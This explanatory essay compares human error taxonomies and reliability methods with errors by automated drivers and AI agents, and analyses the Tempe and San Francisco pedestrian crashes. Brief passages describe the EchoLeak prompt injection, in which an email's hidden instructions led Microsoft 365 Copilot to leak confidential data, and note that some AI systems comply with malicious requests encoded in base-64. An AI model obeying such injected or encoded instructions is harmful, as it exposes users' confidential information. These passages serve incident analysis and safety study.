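# Errors of machine operators compared with catalogued human error

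## What does error-tolerant design take for granted about human error?

Error-tolerant design assumes that human error is roughly predictable, because a designer can guard against an error only if somebody knows roughly what form it will take. Engineers and psychologists use "human error" to mean an action or omission that departs from what a person intended or from what the task required. Researchers have studied it closely since the 1940s, first in military aviation and later in nuclear power, medicine and transport. Designers use the findings to shape equipment and procedures that prevent the errors they expect, make those errors visible or limit the harm.

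Machines now do some of the work that this research was about. A machine operator is a system that performs a control task a person would otherwise perform, and the best-known example is software that drives a car. Such software also makes errors. If these errors fall into recurring forms, as many human errors do, designers can list them and build in protections against them. Otherwise, much of the safety engineer's usual method does not apply.

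### How researchers classify human error

There is no generally agreed definition of error. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason says most people accept that error involves some kind of deviation, and that different classifications serve different purposes. Three classifications matter most here. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a 2021 review, reports that many people in safety-critical industries learned two of them, Rasmussen's and Reason's own, in their basic training.

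The American psychologist Donald Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, studied the narrowest class, slips, which he defined as actions that the person did not intend. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection, and explained them with a model of skilled action. In this model, an intention activates a schema, an organised unit of memory, which activates smaller schemas for the component steps. Each smaller schema fires when circumstances match its triggering conditions closely enough. Errors can therefore occur when the person forms the intention, when schemas become active, or when they fire.

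Norman's driving example shows the second of these routes. He means to stop at the fish store on the way home from the university. The drive to the store is almost the same as the drive home, so he needs one extra schema, for the turn-off, which must be active when he reaches it. If it has faded, he follows the better-learned way home and arrives without fish. Norman calls this a capture error, in which a familiar habit replaces the intended sequence because the two begin alike.

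Jens Rasmussen came to the subject through his work at a Danish atomic energy research laboratory, where he had helped to design a reactor control room and had studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) separated three levels of performance by what controls them. At the skill-based level, practised movements run without conscious attention, as when a driver keeps the car in its lane round a bend. At the rule-based level, the person recognises a situation and applies a stored procedure, as when a driver gives way at a roundabout. At the knowledge-based level, where no stored rule applies, the person has to reason. A driver who meets a flooded road for the first time has to think about the depth of the water and the height of the engine, and may well get it wrong.

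People do not always notice that they have reached that last level. Rasmussen's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The plant had no procedure for what was happening, but its operators told Congress that they had interpreted their gauges through the emergency procedures and kept trying to determine which one applied. Designers have since used the three levels directly. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen propose a method whose first aim is to avoid forcing operators to reason at a higher level than the task demands.

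Reason built on Rasmussen's levels and classified intended acts that went wrong by whether the actions went as planned and whether the plan was adequate. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip (a right plan carried out wrongly) or a lapse (a forgotten step). If they went as planned but missed the goal, the error is a mistake, because the plan was inadequate. Mistakes are rule-based when someone misapplies a good rule or applies a bad one, and knowledge-based when the situation is new. Violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule, form a separate class.

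Driving supplies an example of each:

- **Slip.** In the summer of 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker and tried to pass under a low railway bridge. Six people died. "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus," he told the inquest. Reason classes this as a strong habit intrusion, which is much the same thing as Norman's capture error, and estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are of this kind.
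- **Lapse.** A driver means to stop for fuel and goes past the filling station.
- **Mistake.** A driver brakes on ice exactly as hard as would be right on a dry road.
- **Violation.** A driver speeds to make up lost time.

Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, argues that different types of error have different mechanisms and need different methods of risk management. A reminder helps the driver who forgot the fuel, but the driver on ice needs better information about the road, and a low-fuel warning light does not prevent speeding. Specialists still disagree about how to separate the types. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, credit Reason with a scheme in which lapses, like mistakes, arise during planning. Reason's own chapter groups lapses with slips, as failures of storage or execution. A designer who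 followed the review would look for a fault in the plan of someone who had only forgotten a step.

### From a known error to a changed design

The founding case comes from aviation. During the Second World War, pilots and copilots of several American aircraft, including the P-47 and the B-17, frequently retracted the landing gear after touching down when they meant to retract the flaps. Roscoe (1997) recounts in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* that the army asked Alphonse Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, to find out why. Chapanis saw that the two controls were side by side and were identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, these controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots did not make the error.

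The remedy followed from the comparison. Technicians fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing-gear control and a wedge-shaped end to the flap control, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. After the war, manufacturers standardised the shapes worldwide. Roscoe reports that pilots of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels after landing, but this deserves some caution because he wrote his history largely from recollection and correspondence and gives no accident counts. The reasoning behind the fix does not depend on his report, because Chapanis knew the form of the error and changed the condition that produced it.

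Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then did this systematically. They asked pilots for detailed accounts of errors they had made, or had watched someone make, in reading an instrument, and collected 270. The Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947) sorts all of them into nine categories and lists the frequency of each. The most common was trouble with instruments that need several revolutions or pointers, at 18 per cent. Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet made up 13 per cent of the whole collection. Fitts and Jones concluded that proper instrument design should eliminate most of these errors, once researchers had learned more about what pilots need from a display. They also studied 460 errors in operating controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022).

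Designers elsewhere have worked in the same way, though the protection takes effect at different moments. Hospital staff can connect a feeding tube to an intravenous line by accident, so standards bodies have specified connectors for the two uses that do not fit each other, which makes the wrong connection physically difficult. A customer at a cash machine is likely to forget the card if the money comes out first, because they came for the money. *System changes to improve patient safety* uses this example to show how the order of two steps can build a predictable risk into a system. Machines that return the card first remove that risk. Rumble strips, the grooves along the edge of a road, take effect after a driver's attention has wandered. They make noise and vibration when the tyres cross them, while there may still be time to steer back.

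### Five things a catalogue of errors needs

Error-tolerant designs all rely on an error catalogue, written down or not, that organises the forms errors take, the conditions that provoke them and, where known, their rates. The catalogue is useful only if these forms are limited in number, stable over time and similar across operators. Designers must also know the conditions that provoke the errors, and the operator or someone else must be able to notice signs that an error is under way. Human error meets some of these requirements better than others.

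The case for a limited number of forms is strongest for slips. Reason argues that when attention, memory or information falls short, the mind defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context, so an observer who knows a person's habits can often guess the result. Fitts and Jones sorted 270 instrument errors into nine categories, which also suggests a limited number of forms, though they drew up the categories from the same accounts they sorted. Norman admits that several of his slips would fit more than one heading. The case is weaker for knowledge-based mistakes, which Reason describes as taking a wide variety of forms, so even the catalogue of human error covers new situations less fully.

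At least one study has directly tested whether the types of error people make stay the same over time. Four decades after the original study, Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989), in *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, adapted its questions for flying, driving and using a computer, and sorted the answers into the old categories. The categories for control errors still fit, and the errors of car drivers and computer users looked very similar. The categories for instrument-reading errors fit less well. A plausible reason is that misreading an altimeter by 1,000 feet depends on a particular dial and disappears when that dial is replaced, while reaching for the wrong one of two similar controls depends on people, who change much more slowly than their equipment.

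Error-tolerant design assumes that different operators make similar errors. Otherwise, a designer would have to fit each cockpit to its pilot. Fitts and Jones found that instrument-reading errors were not confined to any one class of pilots or level of experience. Reason describes error traps, situations that keep producing the same kind of error in different people, and cites British studies of trains that passed signals at danger. A very large share of those events involved a small number of signals. That pattern suggests badly placed or inconspicuous signals more than careless drivers, and moving a signal once can help every driver who passes it.

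A designer who knows which conditions provoke an error can anticipate it. Reason names three for absent-minded slips: a routine task in familiar surroundings, attention captured by a worry or a distraction, and some change in the plan or the setting. The Welsh bus driver faced the first and third together. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, judge that researchers can often predict the kind of error people will make, but that their ability to predict when errors will occur, and how many, is very weak. Their judgement is relevant to human reliability analysis, the methods engineers use to estimate the probability of human error in a defined task.

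People have a chance to recover from an error when its signs are noticeable. Norman reasons that to catch a slip, a person must compare what happened with what was meant to happen and notice the difference. One of his informants poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and realised her mistake only when she later wanted coffee. An omission can be even harder to notice, because if someone forgets both the step and the intention behind it, there is little to alert them or an onlooker. Yet people catch many of their errors. *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a 2020 review, describes several mechanisms by which the brain takes account of errors at different stages of an action. Woods and Cook add that the pilots in the Fitts and Jones study often detected a misreading before it caused harm, and that near misses usually happened only when the error coincided with something else.

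### Machines that drive

Software that drives a car repeats a cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and, on some vehicles, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply readings of the surroundings. The software detects and classifies objects in those readings, for example as cars or cyclists. It tracks each object across successive detections to estimate its speed and direction, and predicts where it will be over the next few seconds. Then it plans a path and follows it using the steering, brakes and accelerator. An error early in the cycle can affect the later steps. If the software classifies a waiting cyclist as a signpost, it will predict that the object stays where it is, and the planned path may leave no room for the cyclist to pull out. Some developers now train a single model to cover several or all of these steps, which makes it harder to find where an error entered.

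Much of this software is learned from examples rather than written as rules. To train a neural network to recognise cyclists, engineers collect many images in which people have marked the cyclists, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its output agrees with the marks. Engineers can test what the network does with a cyclist carrying a ladder, but they cannot look up the answer in a rule. Good results on familiar scenes offer little assurance when the road differs from the training examples, a condition known as distribution shift.

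The categories of human error do not fit machine operators well. Reason's scheme classifies errors by whether the actions went as intended. If a car misclassifies a cyclist and then follows its computed path exactly, its error counts as a mistake, and so does almost any error by a vehicle whose brakes and steering work. A category that covers nearly every error gives a designer no guidance, so a catalogue of machine errors needs its own categories.

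It also has to record who was supposed to be watching. In driver assistance, the system steers or brakes while a person must supervise and take over when needed. That person is the safeguard against the software's errors, but is prone to the lapses of attention that Reason describes. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, at least under set conditions such as a mapped part of a city in fair weather, and nobody in the car has to watch the road. The signs of an error must then reach the system itself, remote staff or other road users, because the passenger may be asleep.

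Driving is the main case for comparing human and machine error because it is the best documented. The vehicles operate in public, officials investigate serious crashes, and the cars carry sensors whose recordings can survive a crash. Researchers have also studied human drivers for decades. Machine operators in factories, hospitals or power plants may err differently, so applying findings about driving to them requires care.

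It is reasonable to expect that machine errors will be too varied and changeable to catalogue. Software has no habits of the kind that made the fish-store error foreseeable, and a trained network may not fail where a person would find the task hard. Its errors may take too many forms, arise from conditions that no human would think relevant, and change whenever the developer retrains it. It is also reasonable to expect that a catalogue will work, because engineers can study machine errors in ways that Fitts and Jones could not study pilots' errors. Fitts and Jones had to rely on what pilots remembered and were willing to tell them, and they could not put a pilot back into the same moment to see whether he would misread the altimeter again. Engineers with a vehicle's recorded sensor data can run the same seconds through the software again, change one feature of the scene at a time, and see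 which change removes the error.

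## How do engineers estimate human error, and does the method carry over to machines?

Designers who know what form an error takes can change a lever or a connector to prevent it, but they cannot tell from the form alone how often it will happen. Nuclear engineers need that frequency because they calculate the risk of a reactor accident by combining the chance that equipment fails with the chance that the control-room crew fails to respond properly. They estimate the crew's chance of failure using human reliability analysis. Woods and Cook judged researchers to be very weak at predicting how many errors will occur, so these estimates need checking before anyone applies the method to machines.

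### Turning a task into a probability

Analysts usually divide a task into small actions, assign each action a base error probability, adjust that probability for the conditions, and allow for the chance that one error makes the next more likely. This approach goes back to THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Swain introduced in the 1960s. In THERP, each action either succeeds or fails, and analysts adjust its standard error probability using tabulated performance shaping factors, which are conditions, such as time pressure, that raise or lower the probability of error.

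Dividing a task into sub-tasks can be slow. Larouzee, Martin and Calmon (2023), in *Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT*, studied how inspectors in French nuclear plants read radiographs of welds to look for cracks. They watched the work for two weeks at two plants, held twenty interviews and five focus groups, and divided the task into 31 sub-tasks. Eleven of these only prepare the workspace, before the inspector examines any film.

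The base probabilities come from CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998. CREAM lists a standard probability for each of 13 failure types, including 0.007 for failing to make an observation, 0.02 for a faulty diagnosis, and 0.0005 for acting on the wrong object. An analyst using the table therefore expects a wrong diagnosis forty times as often as an action on the wrong object, before considering who is doing the work or under what conditions.

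HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) reduces the adjustment for conditions to a single formula. Each unfavourable condition has a multiplier, which is the most it could raise the probability of error. The analyst judges what proportion of that full effect applies to the case, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

P = base × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1] × [the same term for each further condition]

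Suppose the base probability of error is 0.003 and the operator is short of time (multiplier 11, proportion 0.4) and inexperienced (multiplier 3, proportion 0.5). The term for time is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the term for inexperience is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The estimated error probability is 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03, or about one error in 33 attempts instead of one in 333.

Analysts set the proportions by judgement, and the estimate is sensitive to them. An analyst who thought the time shortage nearly as bad as it could be (0.8) and the operator a complete novice (1) would get 0.081. A colleague who put both proportions at 0.1 would get about 0.007, lower by a factor of 11, even though both used the same task, base probability and multipliers.

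The last step, dependence, matters whenever one person's work is supposed to catch another's error. A weld that leaked steam in 2016 prompted the study by Larouzee and colleagues. Inspectors had radiographed it three times since 2012, and five qualified people had made six readings of the films without recording a defect. Specialists who later reread the films found an image 70 mm long at the edge of the weld. People making six independent readings would almost never miss it every time. But these readings shared a weakness, because none of the inspection firms had asked the plant for the radiographs taken when the weld was made, which could have pointed them towards a crack that had developed in service. An analyst who ignores dependence and multiplies the separate probabilities will badly underestimate the chance of a joint failure.

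CREAM's main addition to this scheme was to start with the context. In its basic version, the analyst rates nine conditions of the work and counts how many would improve reliability and how many would reduce it. The balance places the operator in one of four control modes, which are, from most to least controlled, strategic, tactical, opportunistic and scrambled. Each mode has a range of error probabilities. The range for the tactical mode, 0.001 to 0.1, is so wide that it is useful for little more than identifying tasks that deserve closer study. Larouzee and colleagues wanted a specific probability, so they used the extended version, which has 13 failure types.

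The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a newer method, IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System), which organises errors by the mental function that failed. The version the NRC introduced in 2022 has five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. It also draws on a large collection of error data, some of which *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces. One pair of entries gives the probability that an operator assessing an emergency without confirming information will dismiss a critical piece of data. The probability is 0.0016 if the operator has no mistaken expectation and 0.25 if they have formed one. The Three Mile Island operators, who kept interpreting their gauges using procedures that did not fit the situation, were in something like the second position. However, both figures come from expert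 judgement, so the database still depends on the kind of opinion that makes HEART's answers vary.

### How the estimates compare with real crews

The NRC supported the first major comparison between such predictions and the behaviour of real crews in simulated accidents, and published the overall results in 2014 as *The International HRA Empirical Study*. Fourteen licensed crews worked through a simple and a complicated version of each of two accidents in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. In one accident a steam generator tube ruptured, and in the other the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators. The researchers defined 15 ways in which a crew could fail, and 13 teams of analysts made 14 sets of predictions using methods that included HEART, CREAM and several versions of THERP. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance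 did not know the predictions.

The crews did much worse in harder conditions. All 14 identified and isolated the ruptured steam generator in the simple version. In the complicated version, where some of the radiation readings that would have helped had failed, 7 did not complete this task as the researchers had defined it.

The analysts' numbers were much less satisfactory. Their probabilities for the same failure varied widely from method to method, although every team had the same detailed description. Several analyses underestimated the probability of failure on the most difficult tasks, in some cases even though the analysts had correctly identified what would trouble the crews. In other cases the probabilities for very easy and very hard tasks differed by less than a factor of ten. According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, the spread of calculated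 and experimental results was "close to three digits", which apparently means a factor approaching a thousand.

None of the methods consistently overestimated or underestimated human error. This is awkward for regulators, who often assume that a particular method gives cautiously high estimates and use it to screen out tasks that need no further study.

The experiment could not show whether an estimate of 0.001 for an easy task was right, because fourteen successes in fourteen attempts are consistent with a true failure rate of anything from zero to nearly one in five. The evidence that the predictions for hard tasks were too low is stronger, because several crews failed those tasks.

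Predictions about dependence were wrong in the opposite direction. Some crews who had lost the normal water supply were too slow to start an emergency method of cooling, and the steam generators boiled dry. Most analysts, using a dependence model from THERP, expected that these crews would probably fail again at the next opportunity. All of these crews started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. The NRC researchers concluded that analysts paid too much attention to fixed features, such as whether the same crew was using the same procedure, and too little to the new information that reaches a crew as an accident develops.

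The methods did better at describing how a crew might fail. Analysts who looked for specific ways of failing, and for the circumstances that would cause them, often anticipated what the crews actually did, though their probabilities were not necessarily closer to the results.

Most of the methods also assume a typical crew, but the real crews differed a good deal in how they communicated, how urgently they worked and how willing they were to act on their own knowledge. The analysts may have differed too, but the international study could not measure this, because doing so would have required several teams for each method. The NRC examined agreement between analysts in a smaller American study. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers both studies and includes comparisons within a single method. Variation in results also led the NRC to develop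 IDHEAS.

One recent response to these weaknesses is to simulate the crew. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that established methods give one operator a fixed error probability, although accidents often develop through the way a team talks and defers to authority. They assigned language models the roles of the operators at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and had them converse during the simulated accidents. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to correct its diagnosis, and the real crew took 138. However, another model monitored the conversation and sent hidden instructions to any "operator" who recovered sooner than the real crew had, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The approach also assumes that a language model in an operator's role will make an operator's errors, which needs evidence.

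### Dividing a machine's task

Human reliability analysts have to work out the steps of a task by watching people. Driving software is often already divided into steps, from detection to planning, and an analyst can estimate errors for each one. That may be impossible when the developer has trained a single model to do all the steps, because it may produce no intermediate results to check.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as programming or shopping by using software tools, rarely have such a clear sequence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, have adapted a scheme from human reliability analysis for them. They borrow its four functions from a 2017 report by Xing and colleagues, which is an early version of IDHEAS for nuclear plants:

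- Observation fails when the agent misses an input or attends to the wrong one. A programming agent that has to add payments to a website might overlook a piece of code that already does part of the job.
- Understanding fails when the agent misses the significance of what it has taken in, for example that customers who subscribe need to pay again every month.
- Decision-making fails when the agent chooses badly among the options. It might build its own form for collecting card numbers, although a safer ready-made one exists.
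- Action execution fails when the agent carries out its choice wrongly, for example by leaving out the code that should handle a declined payment.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean an observable flaw in what an agent does, and they use the category to suggest hypotheses about the cause. They do not assume that the agent has human-like cognition or that its processing follows the four stages.

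The four functions are only the last part of their framework. They also look for the causes behind an agent's visible error, which include system factors, such as its training data or its developer's standing instructions, and contextual factors, such as a vague request or a web page with malicious text. They took the idea of a chain of causes from methods for investigating human accidents, such as HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System). Aviation investigators use HFACS to trace an accident from the unsafe act back to the conditions that preceded it, the supervision and the organisation. It helps them classify causes after an accident, but it doesn't estimate how probable the next accident is.

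The division into functions can also be useful for a car. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the American road safety regulator, describes an empty robotaxi that met a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Observation therefore worked, at least in part, and the failure came in deciding what to do.

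It is often impossible to be so specific. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported to the company. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential information to the attacker. The assistant may have mistaken the instructions for a genuine request, which would be a failure of understanding. It may also have identified them as coming from someone else and complied anyway, which would be a failure of decision-making. Public information does not show which explanation is correct, and each calls for a different remedy.

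### Base probabilities and conditions

Ezell and colleagues propose categories of error but do not measure how often each occurs. These rates would be harder to find for machines than for people. Larouzee and colleagues could take values from a general table and apply them to inspectors reading radiographs, because inspectors, pilots and reactor operators have much the same attention and memory. Pedestrian detectors from two manufacturers may have no comparable similarity, and the rate at which either one misses pedestrians does not indicate how often a language model misreads an instruction, so each system would need its own table.

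Engineers can collect error figures for software quickly, since they can test it on far more cases than any simulator crew could attempt, but they must then decide what counts as one attempt. For a control-room crew, the natural choice is to count each time the task arises. Software that repeated its cycle ten times a second would attempt to detect pedestrians 36,000 times an hour. Missing a pedestrian in one cycle usually does no harm, because the next cycle may correct it, but missing the same pedestrian for two seconds could be fatal. Successive cycles also process nearly the same image, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. For a safety calculation, the analyst would therefore need to know how long misses tend to last as well as the probability of a miss per cycle.

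The performance shaping factors also change for machines. Fatigue and stress no longer apply, while lighting, rare objects, the state of the sensors and the wording of instructions are added. Shortage of time still matters in a different form, because an agent may have a limit on how long it can run or how much text it can process, and Ezell and colleagues list such limits among the contextual factors. Some of the new conditions appear in no table of human performance shaping factors. For example, Ezell and colleagues mention that some AI systems comply with malicious requests they would normally refuse if the user writes the requests in base-64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and symbols.

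HEART's formula is also based on assumptions about people. It increases the effect of a condition in proportion to its severity and multiplies the effects of different conditions as though they did not interact. This is a reasonable approximation for someone whose performance declines gradually as time runs short. A trained network might cope equally well with light and moderate glare, then fail almost completely when the glare gets slightly stronger. It might also handle darkness and rain separately but fail when they occur together. An analyst who tested each condition alone and multiplied the results would not predict that failure.

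Engineers can get around the problem by testing the combinations directly. They can run the software on the same scenes with and without rain, by day and by night, and count the errors. In HEART, an analyst has to judge how far a condition applies, and the comparison with real crews suggests how much error that judgement can introduce. For a machine, measurement can replace much of the judgement, but only for conditions that the testers thought to include.

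### One driver in thousands of cars

Human reliability analysis fits machines least well in its treatment of differences between operators. At Halden, seven of 14 crews failed to isolate the ruptured steam generator in time, so a failure probability of one half described a real division between crews. If 14 copies of the same software had received the same readings, they would probably all have succeeded or all have failed. For a fleet of cars with identical software, an error probability describes how often a difficult situation arises, and is almost no help in predicting which car will handle it badly.

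NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires manufacturers in the United States to estimate what percentage of recalled vehicles actually contain the defect. A company recalling a batch of brake hoses might estimate that a few per cent are faulty. For the flooded-road defect, Waymo reported 3,791 vehicles and 100 per cent. It had given the same percentage for 444 vehicles in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), and did so again for 3,871 vehicles in June 2026. In a December 2025 filing, Waymo defined the affected group by software alone, as cars with any driverless release from 20 August up to the one that replaced it on 5 November.

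The 100 per cent figure means that every car had the flaw, not that every car would have driven into a flood. Waymo's chronology for the May recall lists only the 20 April event. The other cars may not have met deep water on a fast road, in which case their clean record was no evidence that they would have behaved better.

Waymo's cars are not identical either. The May recall covered two generations of the company's system, and one car may have a dirty lens when another does not. AI agents vary more, because many language models generate text partly at random and can give different answers to the same request. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the settings that control this randomness, such as the random seed, so that investigators can reproduce what happened. Even so, two copies of one system are far more alike than two people with the same training, so a second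 copy is a poor check on the first.

The same uniformity makes correction much faster. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when all 3,791 vehicles could operate, to keep them away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. No employer could retrain that many drivers in a day. Like moving a badly placed railway signal, the restriction removes the condition that provokes the error and leaves the operator unchanged. When Waymo filed its report in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

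## What errors did the software make in two crashes with pedestrians?

Waymo's filing on the flooded road gives little detail about why the car drove on. Investigators have reported much more about two crashes in which automated driving systems hit pedestrians, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023. They reconstructed both from the cars' recorded data, in places to a hundredth of a second. The reconstructions show the step at which each error occurred and allow a comparison with what a human driver might have done.

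### The test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a test vehicle was travelling along North Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber's software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

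The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the U.S. federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software kept tracking something at her position until the car hit her.

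The error was in how the software predicted where she would go. It classed each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (unknown) and used the class to assign a goal. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the record of where the object had been, but discarded this history whenever the class changed. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

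Investigators set out the sequence in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moves along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along that lane |
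| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moves along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

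The woman was crossing from left to right, and a few successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. When it kept one classification long enough to build up some history, it combined that history with the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. The car had begun to slow slightly by then, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

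By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have had just enough room to stop if the software had kept the woman's tracking history and correctly predicted her path 2.5 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software classed her as a bicycle heading along the next lane, and the car was nearly 48 metres away. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, and with brakes that responded at once, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph.

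Classing her as a pedestrian might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, although it could project a path from their speed if it kept classing them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the system never classed her correctly because its design did not allow for jaywalkers. Yet people were likely to cross there, because the wide strip between the carriageways had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, though signs told pedestrians to use it. After the crash the city replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs, much as a railway would do with one of Reason's error traps.

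### A second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking beyond the two limits. In an emergency, the software began "action suppression", holding back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the danger remained, the software braked as hard as Uber allowed, but only if this would prevent the crash completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it feared false alarms, which might make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

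In Tempe, the delay used up almost all the time that was left. By the same rough calculation, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have left the car hitting the woman at about 35 mph, because under Uber's limits the braking would have been building up until impact. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, at which far more pedestrians survive. Discarding the history therefore mattered more than the one-second delay, and the low limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered.

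The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, not the software. It found that she failed to do so because her personal phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

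The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked down again from about six seconds until one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the collision. On the human-factors website Visual Expert, a critic argues that some normal drivers would have hit her too. He also objects to the choice of probable cause, because the NTSB itself discusses at length how badly people monitor a machine that rarely fails.

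Uber had removed two other safeguards. It had reduced the crew from two people to one, and its system automatically switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

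### Could a driver have missed her in the same way?

Drivers sometimes look towards a motorcycle or bicycle and then pull out in front of it. Crash researchers call this "looked but failed to see", and a common explanation is that the driver was searching for cars and noticed nothing else. The Tempe crash looks similar from the outside, since a person in full view of the sensors had almost no effect on the car's movement for more than four seconds. Expectations also played a part in both cases. Drivers are slower to notice a pedestrian where few people cross, and Uber's designers had not provided for pedestrians in such places.

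The error happened differently, however. A driver who looks but fails to see never becomes aware of the cyclist, whereas Uber's software registered an object at every stage but lost the connection between one moment and the next. People seldom lose that connection, because they can follow a moving object without knowing what it is. A driver who cannot tell whether a dark shape is a bicycle or a shopping trolley can still see that it is coming into their lane. The nearest human equivalent may be a lapse of memory, as when a driver sees a van in the mirror but has forgotten it by the time they change lanes. People do this only occasionally, but the software discarded the object's history every time it reclassified the object.

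The second for which Uber's software suppressed braking has a closer counterpart in human driving. A surprised driver often needs a second or more to brake, and spends part of that time making sure that the danger is real. But a driver who realises that a collision is unavoidable still brakes as hard as possible to slow the impact and reduce the harm, which Uber's software was not allowed to do.

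### The robotaxi in San Francisco

The second crash involved a robotaxi with nobody inside, run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence of events from Exponent's analysis and the accompanying report by Cruise's lawyers. Parts of the analysis are heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present what happened as favourably to Cruise as possible.

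At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the Cruise car started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

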